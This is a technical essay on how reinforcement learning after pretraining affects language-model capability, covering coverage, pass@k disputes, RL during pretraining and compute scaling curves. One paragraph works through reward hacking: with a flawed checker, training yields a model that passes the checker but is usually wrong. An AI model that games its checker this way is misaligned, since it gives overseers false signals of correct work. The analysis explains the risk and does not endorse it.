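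Google DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go only by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Earlier versions had first learned from thousands of human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, also describes a second network of the same design, trained to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted professional players' moves more accurately than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. After three days, the self-taught player won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

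AlphaGo Zero's training included a cross-entropy loss, which taught the network to predict the moves chosen by its own search. The search then used the improved network to choose better moves in the next round. Training that includes a cross-entropy loss can therefore go far beyond human play if the text or moves being predicted keep getting better.

There is weaker evidence of the same kind for language models. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and measured the loss of three families of models on them. The base model had a lower loss than its further-trained versions in almost every comparison. The effects were small, averaging 0.14 standard deviations for models trained to reason. More confident predictions by the further-trained models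 can't fully explain the difference, because those models were also less accurate at predicting which response a person gave. But their further training had several stages, so the study can't separate the effect of RL from the effects of the other stages.

### The limits that replace the floor

RL has its own limits, the first of which is the highest reward available. A model that already answers every question correctly learns nothing more from the reward, so a developer who wants further progress needs harder questions. The highest average reward can also be below 1 because the prompt lacks information needed to determine the answer, as in the tasks where Majumdar's reliability ceiling is below 1. RL is still limited by uncertainty about the right answer, but not by the frequency of human mistakes or uncertainty about wording.

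The quality of the checker also matters. Suppose 10% of a base model's answers are right, 30% are wrong but accepted by the checker, and 60% are wrong and rejected. The solution with a penalty preserves the relative probabilities of answers that earn the same reward, so training with a small β will produce a model that passes the checker nearly always but is right only a quarter of the time. If the accepted wrong answers earned even slightly more reward than the right ones, a model trained with a small enough β would almost always produce wrong answers.

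In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested a checker that gives random rewards. They used it to train a version of OLMo 3, an open model, on 100 maths questions. The model's score on the GSM8K word problems fell from 86% to about 32%, while its scores on general tests barely changed. Random rewards on a broad set of 10,000 prompts severely lowered its scores on every test. However, a Qwen model that was already strong in mathematics improved with random rewards on a narrow set of maths questions. A rising score alone therefore doesn't prove that a checker works.

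The third limit is that training can only reward answers the model has written. The RL push in the table above therefore shrinks to almost nothing as the chance of a right answer approaches zero. Clay and colleagues showed this with an artificial task in which they rewarded models only for output that contained one particular line from a film.

| Model | Chance of producing the line before RL | After RL |
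|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model failed completely because it never produced the line by chance. The starting probability mattered more than the size of the model.

Rewarding partial progress can get around this limit. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It writes a correct proof about once in a million attempts, so a checker that scores only the finished proof will almost never give a reward. If the checker scores each step, the model needs about two attempts per step, or 40 in total.

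Clay and colleagues used RL to train a model on a competition problem that asks how many pairs of whole numbers satisfy an equation. Before training, the model solved it in about 4% of attempts. Rewarding only the correct final answer raised this to 10%, and also rewarding any of five intermediate steps raised it to 92%. They concluded that RL can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows. But they trained and tested the model on the same problem, and wrote the list of steps from its known solution. The experiment shows that better feedback can overcome a low starting probability, but it doesn't show that such feedback exists for problems nobody has solved.

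### What reinforcement learning needs from the base model

RL needs the base model to assign some probability to good answers, a property that researchers call coverage. Loss is a poor measure of coverage. Suppose again that people are right 10% of the time. One base model is right 20% of the time and another 3.8% of the time. Both have a loss of 0.362 nats on the human answers, but the first produces more than five times as many correct answers for RL to reward.

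*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage for a budget of N attempts per question by how often a response drawn from the training data is at least N times less likely under the model than under the data. If this is rare, N attempts will usually be enough to find answers as good as those in the data. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities, so it can miss a problem with a small share of responses. In the paper's experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse.

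Low loss still helps with coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that the share of badly covered responses is at most the KL divergence over the whole response divided by ln(N/e). But the KL divergence adds up over the tokens, so this guarantee is weak for long responses.

RL needs a lot of computation when coverage is poor, but it isn't necessarily impossible. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) analyses a simplified type of model and considers how many answers an algorithm must check separately from how many it must generate. In theory, an algorithm that deliberately explores unusual answers needs few checks even when coverage is poor. But any algorithm that works by sampling from the model has to generate roughly as many answers as it takes for the base model to produce a good one by chance, which is about ten if the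 base model is right 10% of the time and about a million if it is right once in a million attempts. The paper also shows that exploring step by step can reduce the computation needed, under further assumptions.

### Written reasoning as extra computation

When the context already determines the answer to a question, RL lets a model do more of the computation needed to find it. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so the model can write thousands of tokens of working first, and training reinforces the kinds of working that lead to right answers. In pretraining, the model has to predict the answer wherever the human writer put it, often straight after the question.

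Checking whether a string of 50 bits contains an odd or even number of ones is easy with a running tally but hard in one step. Suppose 1% of the training texts write out the tally and always reach the right answer, while the other 99% give only an answer, which is right half the time. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will be right 50.5% of the time. RL rewards attempts with a tally more often than guesses, so tallies become more common until the model always writes one out and is always right. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) found a similar pattern in small models trained from scratch on this task. When long demonstrations were scarce, next-token prediction alone failed on new strings, but following it with RL succeeded.

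AlphaGo Zero shows how much extra computation can improve play. In Go, the position on the board determines the best move. The fully trained network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played the move it gave the highest probability, without any search, and 5,185 when it also searched possible continuations. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of games.

### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

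Dong and colleagues propose Reinforcement Pre-Training, which uses RL to pretrain a model on ordinary text. The model reads part of a document, writes out its reasoning and then predicts what comes next. It gets a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the document and 0 otherwise. A small model first filters out positions that are easy to predict, because reasoning there would be wasted.

Dong and colleagues tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model that had already been trained to reason, using 4,428 competition maths problems with their solutions. On the hardest positions in similar text, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token rose from 20.4% when it predicted directly to 23.8% when it reasoned first. Before this training, its accuracy when reasoning first was only 1.4%. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, rose from 68.9% to 71.1%. These gains are modest, and the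 experiment doesn't show whether the method would work for a base model reading general web text.

The randomness of text limits this method differently from ordinary pretraining. If three tokens could come next with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the highest average reward is 0.5, which the model gets by always choosing the first. A model that has learned the true probabilities and samples from them gets only 0.375.

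RLP, a method from NVIDIA, uses a reward that is directly tied to the loss. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, have the model write a thought before a token and measure how much the thought improves the prediction:

reward = log (probability of the token after the thought) − log (probability without the thought)

The probability without the thought comes from a slowly updated copy of the model. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the average reward for a thought equals the reduction in loss. The loss after thinking can't be lower than the entropy, because the model writes the thought before it sees the next token. So the average reward can't exceed the copy's reducible loss, and RLP remains subject to the entropy floor. For example, the reward for a thought can be large before the solution of an equation but averages zero before the result of a coin toss.

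In their main experiment, Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied RLP to a base model with 1.7 billion parameters, at one randomly chosen token per document. They compared it with ordinary pretraining on the same text.

| Average score on maths and science tests | Original model | Ordinary pretraining | RLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before later training | 30.3% | 30.9% | 36.0% |
| After later training | 39.3% | 39.9% | 42.5% |

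Thinking before each prediction takes a lot of computation, so RLP on 170 million tokens used as much compute as ordinary pretraining on 6 billion tokens. RLP still scored higher, 43.4% against 38.0%. Its score depended heavily on the length of the thoughts. Limiting them to 64 tokens gave 11.5%, while a limit of 2,048 gave 42.2% and doubling that limit added almost nothing.

On a 12-billion-parameter model, RLP raised the average from 42.8% to 61.3%, but its lead over the ordinary model shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8 after both went through the same later training. Later training would therefore have taught the larger model much of what it learned from RLP.

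*LoopRPT* (2026) applies Reinforcement Pre-Training to models that repeat the same internal layers several times before each prediction, so they can reason without generating intermediate text. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) argues that ordinary text is a poor source of rewards because a passage can continue in many valid ways. Its method, PreRL, keeps rewards for verifiable answers but hides the question when it updates the model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) leaves the pretraining and RL objectives unchanged and tests how early in pretraining RL starts to help. It finds gains on GSM8K after as few as 4 billion tokens of pretraining, far fewer than the Chinchilla law recommends.

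### Does reinforcement learning inherit the limits of pretraining?

Someone who believes in a capability ceiling can accept all of this mathematics and still object that RL is limited by its base model, because the base model has to produce the first good answer.

The best evidence for this objection comes from chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used RL on chess puzzles. For a given amount of RL compute, models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and puzzle performance ranged from −0.93 to −0.99 and was strongest at the largest amounts of RL compute. They found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text.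 For one model size, they could also estimate the score that unlimited RL would approach, and models with lower pretraining loss had higher estimates.

These results show that better pretraining makes RL more effective, but they don't show that pretraining limits what RL can achieve. The models with lower loss had also seen more games, so they probably had better coverage. The models were small, and nothing suggests they were close to the entropy floor. RL also raised the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt at every model size tested. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had given a probability below 5%, though it also reinforced wrong ones. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) likewise found that RL helped on problems the base model often solved and hurt on those it rarely solved.

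For the objection to rescue premise 4, all of the following would have to be true:

1. Making an occasional success reliable does not count as a gain in capability.
2. For any other ability, a base model at the floor produces a good answer so rarely that no affordable number of attempts would find one.
3. Neither partial credit nor practice on easier problems can make those answers more likely.
4. Nothing else, such as a search procedure or worked solutions written for the purpose, can supply good answers to learn from.

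The first condition is hard to defend, since most users would say a model has become more capable if it goes from 10% right to 99% right. The second is plausible for some problems. For example, a base model that predicts human text perfectly might still write a valid proof of a famous open conjecture less than once in a trillion attempts.

The third condition depends on the task. AlphaGo Zero had no base model, but it got useful rewards from its first game because its opponent was equally weak and one side always won. A random text generator would almost never produce a valid proof, so RL on language models needs pretraining first. After pretraining, RL on easier problems can raise the model's chance of solving harder ones. Suppose a model solves 10% of easy problems and one in 100,000 hard ones. If training on the easy problems raises its success on the hard ones to 1%, RL can then train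 on the hard ones directly, and the base model's original chance of solving them no longer sets the limit.

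## What reinforcement learning has added, and where its gains level off

RL could make models more capable without lowering their pretraining loss, which would refute premise 4. Only experiments can show whether it does. Researchers agree that RL makes models much more likely to answer correctly on the first attempt, but they disagree about whether it lets a model solve problems that its base model could not solve even with many attempts.

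### Many attempts at the same problem

The usual measure in this dispute is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on a test, its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@128 is 99.9%. If RL then raises the chance to 80% on half the problems and cuts it to zero on the rest, pass@1 rises to 40%, but pass@128 falls to 50%.

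Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossover in real models. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions of the same models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On the Minerva set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. In a training run the team did itself, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

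With that many attempts, a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The team therefore read the solutions to grade-school problems that each model rarely got right. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model to 23 of 25. Lower policy entropy did not fully explain the RL models' narrower range, because they still trailed the base model after the team raised their temperature until their output was as varied as the base model's.

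Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model bounds what current RL can achieve. But a model never gives any text zero probability, so every base model could write every solution, given enough attempts. The claim is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of attempts. Someone who asks a question once and cannot check the answer benefits from a higher pass@1, which rose without further pretraining.

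### Questions gained and lost

The best-known claim on the other side comes from ProRL, whose researchers ran RL for unusually long and reported solution strategies that the starting model did not have. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes the run as about 2,000 training steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which took 16,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour).

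Four of those researchers also worked on *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which tested ProRL's models question by question. Each model got the same number of attempts, up to 16,384 per question on some tasks. The table gives results for the second version of the ProRL model.

| Which model solved the question at least once | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both | 2,388 |
| Only the ProRL model | 48 |
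| Only the starting model | 175 |
| Neither | 793 |

Some of these changes are luck, since a model that solves a question on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of failing 1,000 times in a row. Luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, but losses were more than three times as common. The imbalance was much smaller for larger models. One 14-billion-parameter model lost 23 questions and gained 8, out of nearly 3,000.

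The pattern also varied by task. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both ProRL and the starting model reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task of counting animals' legs, ProRL led 28% to 4% with one attempt, but the starting model led 40% to 30% with 1,024. ProRL's first version stayed ahead on three tasks at every number of attempts tested.

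However, ProRL's starting model had already learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model trained with RL. The comparison therefore measures only what a second round of RL added, which understates RL's total contribution. Yue and colleagues tested another model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 in this way, called distillation, and it scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. Distillation uses next-token prediction, but on text from a model that RL has improved.

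Wu and colleagues also compared RL with supervised training on the same mathematics dataset, starting from the same model. On Minerva, the RL model scored 41% and the supervised model 36% with one attempt per problem, but with 256 attempts the supervised model scored 67% and the RL model 55%. Training on good examples can therefore expand the range of problems a model can solve more than RL does, at least at this scale.

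### New combinations of old skills

Real mathematics and code appear throughout the training data, so it is hard to know what a base model could already do. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by using artificial functions that transform strings of letters. One function might reverse a string and another might double each letter, so applying both in turn to "abc" gives "ccbbaa". The model first learned the individual functions by next-token training. RL on some combinations then taught it to work out new ones, including chains of more than two functions. Next-token training on the same data did not produce this ability.

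This is direct evidence against premise 4, because the data stayed the same and only the training method changed. The type of practice also mattered. Yuan and colleagues report that RL on single functions made the model excel at those functions but did not teach it to combine them.

Other experiments found narrower effects. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each part needs the result of the one before. After supervised training on two-part chains, RL extended the model's skill to chains of three to five parts. Without that training, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual parts. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL often raised accuracy on isolated mathematical skills above 69%, but it helped much less with problems that combined them. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy.

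*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reused 24 of the string functions and found that adding RL after supervised training substantially improved accuracy on unseen combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) tried the idea on mathematics, joining two problems so that the second needs the answer to the first, then tested the models on chains of three problems.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy after RL on single problems | Accuracy after RL on joined pairs |
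|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These models had learned from two-part chains and improved on three-part ones, a real but small extension. None of these studies shows RL producing a method with no basis in earlier training.

### The difficulty of the practice problems

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems that take 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then ran RL on problems of various lengths and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

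On problems of 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42%. The gains extended to problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost always failed. RL on problems that were far too hard worked less well because the model rarely earned a reward.

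On this account, Yue and colleagues saw no gain at large k because they used tests that base models can already mostly solve with enough attempts. Yuan and colleagues make the same criticism. The advice is to train on problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves, and to choose harder ones as it improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims that a curriculum (a planned sequence of training problems) can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

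The explanation does not cover every case. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, ran RL on Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, using 48,000 mathematics problems. On BoxNet, a planning task that Qwen rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%, which fits the idea that RL helps most where the base model is weak. But on competition mathematics from 2025, the same training raised pass@1024 for one model and lowered it for the other. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training reversed the direction of its change on a programming test.

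Cheng and colleagues also compared Qwen's methods before and after RL, on 240 questions with 16 responses each. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the responses after RL used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to that question. On one programming question, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 responses after RL used binary search, which is faster. Sixteen responses are too few to show that a method is new, because a method that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing among them.

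The same difficulty affects pass@k. If a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, it has about a 10% chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts. If RL raises the success rate to one in 100, the model almost always solves it within 1,024. Measured coverage grows even though the base model could already write the solution.

### Curves that level off

RL gains eventually shrink too. Khatri and colleagues fitted the following curve to the share of test problems that a model solves:

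pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on RL, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the pass rate that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For example, if R₀ is 20%, A is 60%, B is 1 and C_mid is 5,000 GPU-hours, the pass rate reaches 40% after 5,000 GPU-hours, about 56% after 50,000 and about 60% after 500,000.

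The curve predicted results well. For a model with 8 billion parameters, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and the next 50,000 followed it closely. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the fitted ceiling applies to one type of mathematics question. It also applies only to one model and one training recipe:

- Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Three repeat runs of the final recipe varied by only about 0.02.
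- Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling.
- A larger model had a much higher ceiling, and it passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

None of these changes altered the entropy of human text, so that entropy can't be what set the ceiling.

The ceiling A is an extrapolation, like the fitted floor E in the Chinchilla law. Cheng and colleagues compared this curve with a law that has no ceiling, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The two were often nearly indistinguishable over the first 200 training steps. By 350 steps, the model trained on mathematics alone followed the law without a ceiling more closely, while the model trained on mathematics and code had levelled off. Cheng and colleagues note that Meta reported steady gains, as in the law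 without a ceiling, in the training scores of its Muse Spark model. That law must fail at some point, because no pass rate can exceed 100%.

### The policy entropy limit

A second ceiling comes from policy entropy. Cui and colleagues (2025) found an empirical formula for it, which *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives as

R = −a × e^H + b

In the formula R = b − a·e^H, R is the model's performance, H is its average policy entropy per token, and a and b are fitted constants. Since e^H is the perplexity of the model's own output, the score rises linearly as perplexity falls. Entropy can't go below zero, where e^H equals 1, so the score can't go above b − a. With a = 0.5 and b = 1.2, for example, the score is 0.45 at an entropy of 0.4 nats, 0.65 at 0.1 nats and at most 0.70.

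A model with zero policy entropy always writes the same answer to a given question. All its attempts then earn the same reward, so there is no better attempt to reinforce. This limit does not depend on how predictable people's writing is.

The formula describes a tendency that does not always hold. Wu and colleagues found that some RL models became more uncertain about their individual tokens on average, while their final answers became more uniform. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies three factors that affect how policy entropy changes: the limit on the size of each update, the use of attempts from an earlier version of the model, and the variety of the training problems. Developers can therefore influence how soon a model's attempts lose their variety.

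RL also acts mainly on tokens where the model is unsure what to write next. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) attributes effective RL to a minority of these high-entropy tokens. This is plausible because, when an attempt earns a reward, the push on each token's score is proportional to one minus the token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.5 gets 50 times the push of one with a probability of 0.99.

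### The information in a reward

RL needs a lot of compute partly because each reward carries very little information. If the checker only marks an answer right or wrong, each result carries at most 1 bit, and only when both outcomes are equally likely. The average falls to 0.47 bits if the model is right 10% of the time, and to 0.011 bits if it is right once in 1,000 attempts.

A 500-word page has about 3,000 characters, so at roughly 1 bit per character it carries about 3,000 bits. Most of that is entropy, from which a good model learns nothing. If the central estimate is right and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base is 0.023 bits per byte above the floor, only about 70 bits per page are reducible. For the best models, a page therefore offers much less to learn than its 3,000 bits suggest, but still far more than a single reward. An attempt can also be many times longer than a page, and the model has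 to write all of it to get one reward.

Cheng and colleagues' main training run had 200 steps, each with 512 problems and 16 attempts per problem, for a total of about 1.6 million attempts of up to 16,384 tokens each. The rewards carried at most 1.6 million bits in total, about as much as 550 pages of text, yet the training consistently made the models better at mathematics.

A few bits of reward can have a large effect because the model supplies the reasoning and the reward only has to select among its attempts. Choosing one of eight equally likely approaches takes 3 bits. Teaching a model an arbitrary eight-digit number takes about 27 bits, and the model would receive no reward until it guessed the number, which has a one-in-100-million chance on each attempt. RL is therefore much better for teaching which methods to use than for teaching facts. A checker that scores intermediate steps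 provides more bits per attempt, which is one reason partial credit helps.

### The record since late 2024

Developers have increased RL compute quickly, from a low starting point. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL for R1-Zero, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar jump from Grok-3 to Grok-4. Increases of this size soon become large relative to pretraining. Starting from DeepSeek's 3.75%, one tenfold increase brings RL to 37.5% of pretraining compute and a second brings it to 375%. If each tenfold increase adds the same number of points, each gain takes ten times as much additional compute as the one before.

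Pretraining compute grew more slowly over the same period. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI and compute, put annual growth for leading models in early 2026 at less than threefold, down from more than tenfold. He believes that each tenfold increase now improves models less, possibly because developers have already used all the books and are adding text such as Reddit comments. He estimates that pretraining scale now contributes about half as much to AI progress as it did before GPT-4. Ord does not say that the scaling laws have failed, and he wouldn't be surprised if the loss curve had no kink.

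Ord's main example is GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4. OpenAI was disappointed with it and soon withdrew it. He adds that xAI trained a model with even more compute, which ranked only about fifth. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's leading model at the time used only about twice the compute of the original GPT-4.

The reception of GPT-4.5 is weak evidence about the entropy floor. Under the Chinchilla law, a tenfold increase in compute lowers loss only modestly at any distance from the floor. A larger model also costs more to run per answer, so a company may withdraw it even if it is more capable. Ord counts this cost as one reason pretraining slowed. He also excludes gains from smarter pretraining methods, which can lower the loss without more compute.

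The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of performance on many tests, has kept rising by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. If pretraining scale had been the only source of progress, the index should have risen more slowly once growth in that scale slowed. But we can't tell from the index which change was responsible. Better training text and methods may have lowered the pretraining loss of recent models at the same compute, and developers of closed models do not publish that loss. The experiments that hold pretraining fixed and add only RL are therefore stronger evidence against premise 4 than the index is.

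### Separating pretraining, RL and longer reasoning

The effect of RL is especially hard to separate from that of longer reasoning. RL trains the model on the reasoning it writes, so a model often learns to reason longer and better in the same run. The 32,000-token experiment shows that the allowed length affects how much RL can achieve, so the gains from longer answers and from RL can't simply be added together.

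Small controlled experiments better separate the effects of pretraining and RL. Zhang and colleagues varied how often a new setting for word problems appeared in pretraining, always in simple two-step examples, then used the same RL for every model. When the setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the relevant pretraining examples, RL did not extend the model's reasoning to it. At 1%, it did, even for problems with 20 operations.

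They also tested mid-training, a stage of next-token prediction on text close to the RL problems. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by RL scored 10.8% higher than RL alone on the hardest problems. Mid-training makes it harder to tell how much of a real model's ability comes from pretraining and how much from RL, because it uses the pretraining objective on text that developers choose to suit RL.

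Shen and colleagues looked for the best division of compute between pretraining and RL in their chess models, at different amounts of total compute. When total compute was small, it was best to spend nearly all of it on pretraining, because RL did little to improve a weak starting model. As total compute grew, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. Models that had pretrained on more games also improved faster during RL.

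More RL kept raising the share of puzzles that the models solved on the first attempt. For all but the smallest model, though, it hardly changed the share solved within 16 attempts, and extra pretraining often raised that share more than RL did. RL also led the models to consider more candidate moves but not to look further ahead, and they still struggled with lines of play longer than five moves.
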